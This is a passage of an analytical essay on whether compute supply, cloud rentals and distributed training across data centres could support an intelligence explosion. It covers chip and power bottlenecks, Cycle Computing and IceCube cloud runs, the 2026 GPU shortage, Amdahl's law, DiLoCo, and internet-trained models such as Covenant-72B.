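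In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra used a more elaborate version of the method. She used the human brain as a guide to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, then forecast when somebody could afford it. Her forecast of around 2050 depended on the price of computing, spending and progress in algorithms. According to a later discussion on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, most of her inputs were about right, but she set progress in algorithms much too low, which made her date too late. For that input, she started from a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a given result halved every 16 months. This is a gain of about 1.7-fold a year, well below today's estimates.

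Cotra's date could still be right, since the system she was forecasting does not yet exist. But Bostrom's case and hers both show that hardware growth has been easier to predict than software progress.

### What could slow the build-out

The supply of chips depends on a few factories. In an AI chip, a process called advanced packaging joins a logic die, which does the arithmetic, to stacks of fast memory. According to Epoch AI, the four largest American designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and fast memory in 2025 but only about 12% of its advanced logic.

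Chip packaging was the main shortage in late 2024 and early 2025. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC eased it by raising its packaging capacity from around 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. This suggests that a factory bottleneck can ease within a year or two when customers will pay.

Fast memory has become a bottleneck. All three makers have practically sold out, and the shortage will probably last through 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Major customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three.

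Advanced logic could become the next bottleneck as AI chips move to TSMC's newer processes. AI chips use 12% of the wafers, and AI companies can get more by outbidding the makers of phones and personal computers. But even if they bought every wafer, their use could grow only about eightfold, or three doublings. After that, it could grow no faster than the factories' output.

Electricity is harder to judge. The Stanford page assumes that computing can grow only as fast as its slowest-growing input, which it identifies as energy capacity, at 15% a year. Yet the power use of the largest AI data centre has been growing by 130% a year. AI has outgrown the energy supply because it started with a small share of it, and it can continue to do so as long as other users can spare the power or developers can generate their own. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) reports that the largest sites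 proposed in the first half of 2026 would run entirely off the grid. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected that the leading machine of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, according to a summary by Human Progress. If the Wisconsin site reaches its planned size in May 2028, two more doublings, each taking a year, would bring the power use of the largest data centre to that level in 2030.

A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so a 9-gigawatt one would cost around $340 billion at today's prices. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will invest $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Their investment was due to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Once it does, they have to draw on savings,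 borrow or find outside investors. After studying Anthropic's expansion, Epoch AI concluded that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the first thing to stop the leading developers. They can raise the money as long as investors expect revenue to keep growing, so a disappointing year for AI sales could slow the hardware trend before limits on manufacturing or power supply do.

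## Clusters rented from the cloud

A large data centre takes years to build, but anyone can rent computing power the same day if a cloud provider has spare machines. Since about 2010, drug companies and scientists have rented clusters of thousands of machines for a few hours at a time. The largest of these runs show how quickly a customer can assemble a cluster and what kind of work it can do.

### From request to shutdown

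Cloud customers usually rent virtual machines, which Amazon calls instances. A virtual machine is a share of a physical computer that software makes behave like a separate computer. Anyone can start one by hand, but managing thousands takes a program that requests the machines, sets them up, gives them work and returns them.

A well-documented example is a 2019 run for IceCube, an observatory that detects neutrinos with 5,160 light sensors in the ice at the South Pole. The run simulated how light travels through the ice, using graphics processing units (GPUs), the family of chips that includes the H100. *Running a Pre-Exascale, Geographically Distributed, Multi-Cloud Scientific Simulation* (Sfiligoi, Wuerthwein and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team rented the GPUs from Amazon, Microsoft and Google at once.

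The team first made a disk image for each provider, a file containing everything a machine needed to start work, including the simulation program. It also copied the input data to storage in many places, because nobody knew where machines would be available. Scripts then requested machines in 28 regions, the separate groups of data centres that make up a provider's cloud. Each new machine looked up which region it was in, finished configuring itself and registered with a scheduler called HTCondor. The scheduler kept a list of machines and a queue of jobs, and assigned jobs to machines. Each machine fetched the input for its job from nearby storage, ran the simulation, saved the result and took the next job.

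At this scale the scheduler can become overloaded. Every new machine must pass a security check, which is slow over long distances, so the team placed helper programs in the major regions to register machines locally. Each queue could handle about 12,000 running jobs, so the team set up thirty queues.

Returning the machines was harder than starting them. Microsoft kept charging for a machine after it had shut itself down, until the customer formally returned it. Google's system started a new machine whenever one stopped. In a few regions, bugs caused thousands of extra machines to start during the shutdown, and the team had to find them and turn them off by hand.

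### Spot prices

Cloud providers always have some machines that nobody is renting, and many sell this spare capacity at a discount, on condition that they can take it back at any time. Amazon calls these machines spot instances, and in the early 2010s it sold them in a kind of auction. Sfiligoi and colleagues report that in 2019 spot instances cost about a third of the full price.

When a provider withdraws a machine mid-job, the unfinished work is lost unless the program has saved its progress elsewhere, in a checkpoint. The scheduler puts the job back in the queue, and another machine restarts it. These interruptions matter little if the jobs are short and independent. During the IceCube run, providers withdrew about 2% of the discounted machines. Even if each withdrawal had wasted a whole job, the loss would have been far smaller than the saving of two thirds.

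Having machines withdrawn matters far more when they all work on one job in step. Suppose a cluster has 1,000 machines, each with a 1% chance of being withdrawn in any hour, so that it loses ten an hour on average. If the machines run independent jobs, ten jobs start again and the other 990 machines carry on. If every machine needs the others' results, the whole cluster stops every six minutes on average and has to go back to its last checkpoint.

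### Cycle Computing's runs

Cycle Computing, a company founded in 2005, built rented clusters for other companies. It had one program to request machines from Amazon and another to monitor the jobs and direct the scheduler, according to The Register's *Cycle Computing fires up 10,000-core HPC cloud on EC2*. In early 2011 it used them to build a cluster of 10,000 cores for the biotechnology company Genentech. (A core is the part of a processor that carries out instructions, and most processors have several.)

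That July, Cycle built a cluster three times as large for an unnamed drug company. Brodkin (2011), in *$1,279-per-hour, 30,000-core cluster built on Amazon EC2 cloud*, reports that it joined 3,809 machines in the United States and Europe, with 30,472 cores, 26.7 terabytes of working memory and 2,000 terabytes of disk space. It ran for about seven hours at a peak cost of $1,279 an hour, including Cycle's fee. The company used it to model molecules, a job that would have taken well over a week on its own computers.

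Three larger runs followed. The totals for the first three rows in the table are the hourly rate multiplied by the running time.

| Run | Machines | Cores | Running time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2011, protein analysis | – | 10,000 | 8 hours | about $8,500 |
| July 2011, molecular modelling | 3,809 | 30,472 | 7 hours | about $9,000 |
| 2012, drug screening | 6,742 | 51,132 | 3 hours | about $14,500 |
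| Early 2013, cancer drug screening | 10,598 | – | 9 hours | $4,362 |
| November 2013, solar materials | 16,788 | 156,314 | 18 hours | $33,000 |

The 2012 run changed the scientists' method and shortened their wait. Schrödinger, a software company, was looking for molecules that would bind to a protein involved in disease. To save computing time, its customers usually ran a rough simulation on every candidate, then ran a better one, which took ten times as much computing, on only the most promising tenth. The Register's *Cycle fires up 50,000-core HPC cluster on Amazon EC2* (2012) explains that the rough simulation could reject good drugs. On the rented cluster, Schrödinger ran the better simulation on all 7 million compounds, in 21 million shapes. Bio-IT World's *Going Up* (2012) puts the work at 12.5 processor-years and reports that a similar analysis would have taken about 11 days on the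 company's own 400 cores.

For the 2013 cancer run, Cycle needed two hours to set up the cluster before the nine hours of work began. Cycle estimated that a single machine would have taken 341,700 hours, or 39 years, and that a data centre for the job would have cost $44 million, according to Computerworld's *Cycle Computing spins up 10,600 instances in Amazon's cloud* (2013).

Comparing rental prices with the price of a data centre makes renting look cheaper than it is for sustained work. The Register estimated that a cluster like the one from 2012 would cost $10 million to $15 million to buy. At $4,828 an hour, renting it continuously would cost that much within three to four months, though an owner would also have to pay for electricity and staff. Renting is much cheaper than buying for an afternoon of work, but an intelligence explosion that lasted a year would need its computers continuously.

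The last of these runs had a theoretical peak speed of 1.21 × 10^15 operations a second (Brodkin 2013, *18 hours, $33K, and 156,314 cores*), slightly more than Carlsmith's estimate of what would probably be enough to match a human brain. So by 2013 a chemistry professor could rent that much computing power for $33,000, but nobody had software that could turn it into a mind. The cluster was also poorly suited to doing a brain's work, because its machines were spread over eight regions from Virginia to Singapore and hardly communicated. Cycle's earlier clusters also lacked enough fast memory. The July 2011 cluster had enough disk space to hold Bostrom's 500 terabytes for the brain four times over, but its working memory could hold only about a twentieth of those 500 terabytes.

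### Every GPU for sale

Later runs used GPUs, which do far more arithmetic per machine. The IceCube team first planned to rent only from Amazon but found that Amazon did not have enough GPUs, according to HPCwire. It therefore set out to rent every GPU the three largest providers had for sale worldwide. On 16 November 2019 it reached about 51,500 GPUs (Zverina, 2019, *SDSC and IceCube Center Conduct GPU Cloudburst Experiment*).

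Two thirds of the machines were running half an hour after the first request, and the number peaked within two hours. Together they had a theoretical speed of 380 petaflops, or 3.8 × 10^17 operations a second. Sfiligoi and colleagues knew of no larger scientific run in the cloud by that measure, though Clemson University had used 2.1 million virtual processors from a single provider. At list prices for spot machines, the cluster would have cost just under $20,000 an hour.

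The half-hour does not include months of preparation. Providers limit how many machines a customer can start, perhaps to protect people from bills they cannot pay. Their ordinary staff had no authority to raise the limits far enough, so the team had to persuade senior managers at all three companies that it could pay and knew what it was doing, which took longer than any technical step.

The number of chips also overstates the cluster's power, because the cluster included eight generations of GPU. The two oldest types used about a quarter of the machine time but produced less than 8% of the results. In a second run a few months later, the team rented only the spot machines that gave the best value. UC San Diego's *Second GPU Cloudburst Experiment Yields New Findings* reports that 15,000 GPUs then provided 170 petaflops, nearly half the earlier speed with less than a third of the chips.

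The team later kept a smaller cluster running for longer. *Expanding IceCube GPU computing into the Clouds* (2021) describes a two-week run that delivered 16,000 GPU-days for about $58,000, or 15 cents per GPU-hour. The run more than doubled the GPU time available to IceCube, and the scientists' jobs ran unchanged on the rented machines.

Even the 2019 cluster was small by the standards of present AI. About 380 H100s, or 48 standard servers, have the same peak speed, though in less precise arithmetic than IceCube used. The run is good evidence that someone with money and permission could collect most of the spare GPUs in the cloud within an hour or so, though the computing power they would get depends on how many are spare.

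### Work that does not need a network

All these jobs were embarrassingly parallel. One molecule's fit to a protein does not depend on another's, and one particle of light does not affect the path of the next, so it did not matter that some machines were on different continents.

Amazon's own 2010 cluster, which was separate from Cycle's, gives an idea of how rented machines perform on work that requires them to exchange results as they go. Amazon entered it for the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers ranked by Linpack, a test in which all the machines solve one large set of equations together. TOP500's *Amazon EC2 Cluster Compute Instances* records that the cluster had 7,040 cores connected by 10-gigabit Ethernet, an ordinary type of network. The cluster reached 41.8 teraflops (trillions of operations a second) out of a theoretical 82.5 and ranked 233rd.

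Amazon had built this cluster from a new type of virtual machine for customers whose programs exchange a lot of data between machines. According to All Things Distributed's *Expanding the Cloud*, Amazon's existing machines had not suited such programs, so customers could place the new ones close together on a faster network. The cluster reached only half its theoretical speed on the Linpack benchmark. A later Amazon cluster with 17,024 cores reached about two-thirds, or 240 out of 354 teraflops.

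In theory, Cycle's 2013 cluster was more than three times as fast as that later machine, but it would have achieved a much smaller share of its theoretical speed on Linpack. Cycle's chief executive, Jason Stowe, told Brodkin that a high score requires machines that are physically close together. He argued that the test mattered little for his customers, whose jobs could use every core at once.

Stowe also thought that people overestimated how much work needs a fast network. He told HPCwire that at least two programs written for tightly connected machines had run up to 40% better on Amazon's cloud than on a company's own cluster with a faster network, because the programs turned out to need very little communication between machines. Stowe had a commercial interest in cloud computing, but he accepted that jobs such as weather simulation need the fastest connections.

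An intelligence explosion would include both kinds of work. If an artificial researcher fits on one server, a thousand copies can run on a thousand servers in different places, much as Cycle's simulations did. Experiments small enough for a single server can be spread out in the same way. Training a large model is closer to Linpack. Machines gathered from all over the world would therefore be more useful for running additional artificial researchers than for training their successor.

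### Renting AI chips in 2026

Cycle and the IceCube team could build their clusters because providers had machines to spare. In 2025, providers still had some AI chips to spare and competed on price. But by the spring of 2026, they had sold out of every type of GPU that customers could rent without a contract, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Half the companies that SemiAnalysis asked for just 64 H100s or H200s had none left, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before late summer. Some renters were subletting parts of their clusters.

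Most AI chips never reach the short-term rental market. Large providers prefer contracts of at least a year, and AI laboratories sign for four or five years, often before the chips are installed. One contract can cover 50 or 100 megawatts, enough for about 24,000 or 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The laboratory often helps design the network and storage, so it gets a cluster suitable for training. Laboratories have also been renewing contracts on their older chips, which keeps those off the short-term market too.

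CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, increased its average contract length from four years to five during 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. By the end of September 2026, customers had committed to pay the company $132.5 billion in the future (CoreWeave, 2026), equal to about nine years of revenue at the rate of its latest quarter.

CoreWeave's chief executive told investors that demand was ten times the capacity it had left to sell through 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *CoreWeave Says Demand Is Outstripping Capacity*. A company with some $47 billion of debt has good reason to emphasise demand, and customers who cannot find chips may ask several sellers to fill the same order. But CoreWeave still found buyers after raising its prices by 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout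 Third Quarter* (2026).

Rents have gone up across the market, even for old chips, which normally become cheaper when better ones appear. By SemiAnalysis' index, a one-year contract for an H100 cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. iXBT's *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) reports that Silicon Data's index rose from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 by August. Estimates for newer chips vary widely. Silicon Data found that the rent of a B200 had risen by less than a fifth by August, while Ornn Data put the rise at 120% by October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

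Part of the confusion comes from mixing different kinds of price. In mid-October, customers paid $2.74 an hour for an H100, while the typical advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives a typical advertised price of $3.92 in November for an H100 without a contract.

The spot market still exists but offers smaller discounts. Sarı found that spot machines with recent GPUs were about 46% cheaper than ordinary ones, whereas the IceCube team could save two thirds in 2019. Sellers confirmed that they had chips available in only 30% of the listings for H100s, 15% for B200s and 10% for the newer B300s, but many sellers did not say whether they had any in stock.

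At November's advertised price, renting 50,000 H100s would cost about $200,000 an hour, which a leading AI company could easily afford. But there is little reason to think it could find that many on short notice. The shortage of chips developed within about half a year and could end as new data centres open or if investment in AI collapses. An AI that could do the work of a researcher would tend to worsen the shortage, because the owners of suitable chips would want to use them to run the AI themselves.

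### Who uses the world's AI chips

A company that can't find spare chips can try to outbid their current users. How much it could gain depends on how many chips it already has. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers together probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller AI companies, systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media, and many other uses.

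In September 2026, Epoch AI published more detailed estimates for December 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

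The five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in total. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then, but some were not yet installed. If chips take three months to enter service, about 16 million were working, and the five developers used 38% of them. If chips take six months, only 12 million were working, and the developers used about half.

These figures imply a limit on how much compute a single company could gain by renting. If OpenAI had rented all 16 million working H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, its compute would have grown about ninefold, or a little over three doublings, and everyone else would have had to stop running AI. In a more realistic example, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has some 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone equalled about a quarter of the compute Anthropic was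 using at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports that the deal would cost up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on compute in all of 2025.

Deals like this let a developer grow faster than the world's supply of chips, but only until it has a large share of that supply. Epoch AI gives the example of two leading companies that start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own each year while the total triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. With so little left to rent, they could then grow only about as fast as the industry produced new chips.

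## Whether machines in different places can work as one

A company that rents chips wherever it can find them ends up with machines in many places. Adding up their cores, or their operations per second, gives the most they could do together. How much they achieve depends on the job, because some steps have to happen in order and machines that need each other's results have to wait for the network.

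### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the sequential part of a job limits how much extra machines can help. If a fraction *s* of the job has to run in sequence and *n* machines share the rest equally, the job runs faster than on one machine by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{s + \dfrac{1-s}{n}}$$

Suppose a job takes one machine 100 hours, and one of those hours is sequential, so *s* is 0.01. A hundred machines do the job about 50 times as fast, a thousand do it 91 times as fast, and ten thousand do it 99 times as fast. Adding more machines can never make it more than 100 times as fast, because the sequential hour remains. Cycle Computing's 156,314 rented cores would have done such a job hardly faster than 10,000. They were useful for simulating separate molecules because that work has almost no sequential part.

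The limit is less strict when people use more machines for a bigger job. If the sequential part stays at one hour while the rest grows from 99 hours to 9,900, ten thousand machines finish in about two hours, nearly 5,000 times as fast as one.

Thousands of chips can share the work on each adjustment of a language model's weights during training, but the adjustments must happen one after another, because each starts from the result of the last. DeepSeek V3, a model with 671 billion weights, went through about 235,000 adjustments, each based on a batch of 63 million tokens, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). In a 90-day run, each adjustment would take about 33 seconds. If the chips spent three of those seconds waiting for the network, and adding chips did not shorten the wait, even an unlimited number of chips could make the run only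 11 times faster.

### Three ways to split a model

Developers can divide the data, the layers or the matrices among chips, and the choice determines what has to travel over the network.

Developers can split the data by giving each group of chips a complete copy of the model and a different part of the batch. Each group calculates a proposed change to every weight, and the groups then average these changes, so they exchange one number per weight at every step. Each group also needs enough memory for the whole model.

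Splitting the layers removes that requirement. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and different chips can hold different layers. Each chip passes its intermediate results, called activations, to the chip with the next layer, and corrections later travel back. The traffic depends on the amount of text and the width of the model, which is how many numbers represent each token. At two bytes a number, a model 8,192 numbers wide sends about 16 kilobytes per token between neighbouring chips. This traffic grows in proportion to the width, but the arithmetic grows with the square of the width. Epoch AI points out that larger models therefore spend relatively less time on communication.

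Developers can split the matrices, the large grids of weights inside each layer, among chips. Each chip multiplies its own block, and the chips have to combine their partial results before the calculation can continue. They usually do this twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. A model with 80 layers therefore needs 320 exchanges for each piece of the batch, so developers normally split matrices only among chips with very fast links, such as those in one server.

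A model that uses only some of its weights for each token can also be split across chips, with different chips holding different groups of weights. The chips then have to send each token to the right group. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes training such a model, with about a trillion weights, on shared public computers. People had considered this infeasible, partly because of the links between the chips.

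Large training runs combine these methods, typically splitting matrices within a server, layers among nearby servers, and data among groups of servers further apart. Splitting the data is the natural choice between cities because the groups need to communicate only once per step, but each exchange is enormous.

### Sending one update

A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, produces an update of 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A link that carries 10 gigabits a second needs 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes, to send the update one way. Sending 235,000 such updates would take 12 years, not counting the time spent on computation.

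Parallel links reduce the transfer time in proportion to their number, because each chip can send its own slice of the update. A hundred links of 400 gigabits per second each would carry the whole update in 0.4 seconds. A data centre has many such links over short distances, but a developer that wants the same capacity between two cities has to find or lay the fibre.

Developers can also shrink the update by using fewer bits for each number or sending only the largest changes. The training method behind Covenant-72B, a model that volunteers trained over the internet, does both. It divides the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends the 64 largest from each (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). Every number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, which averages 0.22 bits per weight. That is 146 times less than sending four bytes per weight and 73 times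 less than sending two. Each participant also saves what it left out and adds it to the next update, so small changes are eventually sent.

The table shows how long one link, or a group of links, needs to send the update for a trillion weights.

| Connection | Full update, 2 terabytes | Compressed update, 27 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Home upload, 60 megabits a second | 3 days | 1 hour |
| One 10-gigabit link | 27 minutes | 22 seconds |
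| One 400-gigabit link | 40 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| A hundred 400-gigabit links | 0.4 seconds | 0.005 seconds |

### Exchanging updates rarely

The groups can reduce communication further by exchanging updates less often. The idea comes from federated learning, in which phones or other devices train a shared model on data that stays on each device. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind adapted it to large language models in 2023 with a method called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training).

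In DiLoCo, each cluster starts with the same weights and trains alone for *H* steps on its own share of the data. It then subtracts its new weights from the old ones. If there are *M* clusters, and cluster *m* has gone from the shared weights *θ* to its own weights *θ_m*, the average change is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\theta - \theta_m\right)$$

The system uses this average and the direction of earlier changes to adjust the shared weights, and the clusters resume training from the result. DiLoCo's developers found that clusters could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cuts the traffic 500-fold.

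However, the clusters' copies of the model diverge while they train separately. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that the longer they do so, the less the average of their updates resembles the update that closely coordinated chips would have produced. Adding clusters also makes training less efficient. According to Epoch AI, a developer using eight clusters instead of one would need about 1.5 times as much compute for the same result. If the trend continued to 10,000 clusters, the developer would need six times as much, though nobody has tried anything close to that number.

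Even a slow link looks adequate if sites compress their updates and exchange them rarely. If two sites trained a trillion-weight model for 30 steps of 33 seconds each and then sent each other compressed updates over one 10-gigabit link, sending would add about 2% to the running time. But this calculation assumes the method works as well at a trillion weights as it did at 72 billion.

DiLoCo reduces the total traffic but still sends each update in one burst. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends different parts of the model at different times while the chips keep training. The clusters still have to stay synchronized, so one slow or broken cluster can delay the others.

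Breakdowns are a serious problem in very large machines. If each chip fails once a year on average, a machine with 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) simulated such a machine in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. With conventional training, it did useful work 27% of the time, or 58% if the software could carry on with the remaining chips. They then divided the machine into eight groups that never waited for one another, with a central program collecting updates from whichever groups were ready. The machine then did useful work 88% of the time.

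They also tested what happens when extra machines become available for part of a run, as spare cloud capacity might. With conventional training, adding 25%, 50% or 100% more machines made the run slightly slower, because the new machines had to receive a copy of the model and then slowed every exchange between machines. Only quadrupling the number of machines helped, cutting the running time by 20%. With the new method, quadrupling them cut it by 38%, almost exactly what the extra computing power allowed.

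These tests used a model with only 2 billion weights. Google has also trained a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would have been on the same links. It also calculates that training across eight data centres needs 0.84 gigabits a second with this method and 198 with conventional ones. In the paper's benchmark comparison, models trained with the method averaged 64.1% and conventionally trained models 64.4%. This is strong evidence that distance need not harm a small model, but the leading models are far larger.

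### Training over the internet

Several groups have trained models on machines with different owners, connected by the ordinary internet. The table compares three of these runs. The total computation for the two 2026 runs is calculated at six operations per weight per token.

| Run | Weights | Training text | Chips | Time spent training | Total computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | up to 112 H100s | 82% | 6 × 10^22 FLOP |
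| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | up to about 160 B200s | 94.5% | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Orion-100B, 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion tokens | 48 A100s | 82% | 7 × 10^20 FLOP |

Covenant-72B is the most convincing of the three, because it produced a usable model. Anyone with eight B200 chips could join or leave at any time, and at least 70 participants did some of the training. A program checked whether each participant's update improved the model before including it, to guard against cheating and faulty machines. In each round, up to 20 participants trained for 20 minutes and then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates.

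Lidin and colleagues report connection limits of 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads. These limits probably apply to each chip, since one participant's compressed update would be about 2 gigabytes and would take more than two minutes to upload at 110 megabits a second.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, released in 2023 and trained on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%. Covenant-72B did worse on some other tests, including one of common-sense sentence completion, on which it scored 80.6% and Meta's model scored 84.3%. The two models were trained on different data as well as over different networks, so these scores cannot isolate the effect of training over the internet. Covenant-72B still did much better than Consilience, an earlier internet-trained model with 40 billion weights, which scored 24.2%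 on MMLU, no better than guessing.

Covenant-72B's participants each held a complete copy of the model, but Orion-100B split the layers among 16 chips, so a participant needed only one A100, an older Nvidia chip that rents for about $1.25 an hour. The chips were in five American data centres, and compression reduced each transfer of activations from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that training ran about 65% as fast as it would have on chips in one place. The system also spent 18% of its time combining the weights of its three copies, which reduced the overall speed to roughly half that of chips in one place. Cruz expects that combining the weights a tenth as often would nearly eliminate this second delay without harming the model, though research on drifting clusters suggests a less optimistic view.

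Orion-100B was a two-day test that did not produce a finished model. At its speed of 9,000 tokens a second, training on 30 trillion tokens would take more than a century. The company 0G has a rival claim to the largest model, with 107 billion weights in 2025. It too presents its result as a demonstration of a training system.

All these runs are tiny compared with those of the leading developers. Covenant-72B took about a fortieth of the computation that 10,000 H100s could do in 90 days. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet were about a thousandth of the size of the largest conventional ones, such as xAI's Grok 4, and Covenant-72B falls in the same range. The network that trained it performed about 9 × 10^17 operations a second, while Epoch AI estimated that Microsoft's Atlanta data centre could perform 3 × 10^20. At that rate, the data centre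 could do all of Covenant-72B's arithmetic in less than half an hour.

Training runs over the internet have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the leading developers' runs. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI does not expect this by 2030, because the volunteers would have to find so many chips. The largest volunteer computing project, Folding@home, which simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second at its peak. If its hardware had been suitable for AI, it could have completed a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about the size of GPT-4's, in 100 days. So a shortage of willing chip owners seems to limit these projects more than internet speed does.

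### Training across a company's own data centres

Large companies can avoid most of these compromises by building their own networks. Google trained its first Gemini model across several data centres, according to the reference page *Multicluster training*. Google put a complete copy of the model on each group of 4,096 chips, and the groups exchanged updates synchronously. OpenAI has confirmed that it also used several clusters to train GPT-4.5.

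Developers have a growing reason to make machines in different places work as one, because one site may not have enough electricity, cooling or space. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing networks to connect AI chips in different buildings or regions.

Microsoft has built one of the largest of these networks. According to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, it links a data centre in Atlanta, which opened in October 2025, with another in Wisconsin. Microsoft announced the connected sites as an "AI superfactory" that November but finished the first Wisconsin data centre only in June 2026, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026). ServerNews' *ЦОД проекта Fairwater заработал в Висконсине* reports that this data centre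 has hundreds of thousands of Nvidia GB200 chips. Microsoft added 120,000 miles of fibre in the United States for its AI network, which Microsoft says can carry up to 400 terabits a second.

If a single training run could use all that capacity, sending the update for a trillion weights would take 0.04 seconds. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run for a model with 72 trillion weights. That model's update would be 144 terabytes and would take about three seconds to send. The capacity between any two sites is presumably lower than the network's total, but a company with this much fibre could train one model in several cities without having to exchange updates rarely or compress them heavily.

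Data centres can be connected without training one model together. According to Converge Digest, Microsoft can also assign different kinds of work to different sites, such as initial training, later refinement and producing artificial data. Sites that divide the work this way exchange finished models and text, which takes much less network capacity than sharing every training update.

### Separate copies need little communication

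A trained model can be sent to another site quickly. A 10-gigabit link could send Kimi K2.6's 500 gigabytes of weights to a distant data centre in about seven minutes. Any number of copies could then run there without further contact with the original site.

Copies that work together can exchange text, which is compact. If each copy writes ten tokens a second, at four bytes a token, a million copies write 40 megabytes a second in total. A fast home internet connection could carry three times as much.

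Reinforcement learning, an increasingly important part of training, also consists mostly of running separate copies of a model. The copies attempt many problems, a program scores their answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely. The copies can use weights that are a few steps out of date, so they can keep working while new ones are on the way. Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, collected answers this way from more than 800 machines to train INTELLECT-2. The machines that produced answers used about four times as much compute as those that adjusted the weights. As developers put more of their compute into this kind of training, distant chips become more useful to them.

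### Bandwidth and the speed of light

Loosemore and Goertzel considered whether limited bandwidth, either between AI systems or within one, might hold back an intelligence explosion. They thought bandwidth between systems would hardly matter, because research divides into many separate problems. There would be a shortage only if AIs sat idle while waiting for a free channel to communicate.

The arithmetic suggests that a million copies in different places could work together, at least while they communicate in text. The others would write ten million tokens every second, and a copy would reach the limit of what it could read long before the network reached the limit of what it could deliver. This doesn't show whether research can be divided so neatly among AI workers. Copies that shared what they had learned by changing their weights would also need far more bandwidth, because they would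 have to exchange the same huge updates that clusters exchange in training.

Loosemore and Goertzel were more concerned about bandwidth within one system. They imagined a working memory in which every part must connect to every other, so ten times as many parts need about a hundred times as many connections. This could limit how deeply an AI can think. Today's language models have a similar problem with long contexts, because they process each new token in relation to all the earlier ones.

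Loosemore and Goertzel expected that an AI could become several orders of magnitude faster than a brain before reaching a speed limit, since neurons exchange signals only about once a millisecond. Their estimate assumed a brain-like design. Language models reach a limit much sooner, because memory bandwidth already restricts a large model on an H100 to a few times the speed of human thought.

They also replied that it would be a strange coincidence if delays from the speed of light cancelled the thousandfold speedup they expected from electronics. The brain uses slow nerve cells because silicon and copper weren't available to evolution, so its speed is not evidence that faster designs would fail.

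How well this reply holds up depends on the size of the machine. Light travels about 200 kilometres through glass fibre in a millisecond. A machine whose parts exchanged signals about once a millisecond, as neurons do, could therefore stretch across a small country. If it ran a thousand times as fast, its signals would have to arrive within a microsecond, and its parts could be no more than 200 metres apart. A machine in one building could therefore reach the thousandfold speedup, but one spread over several cities could not.

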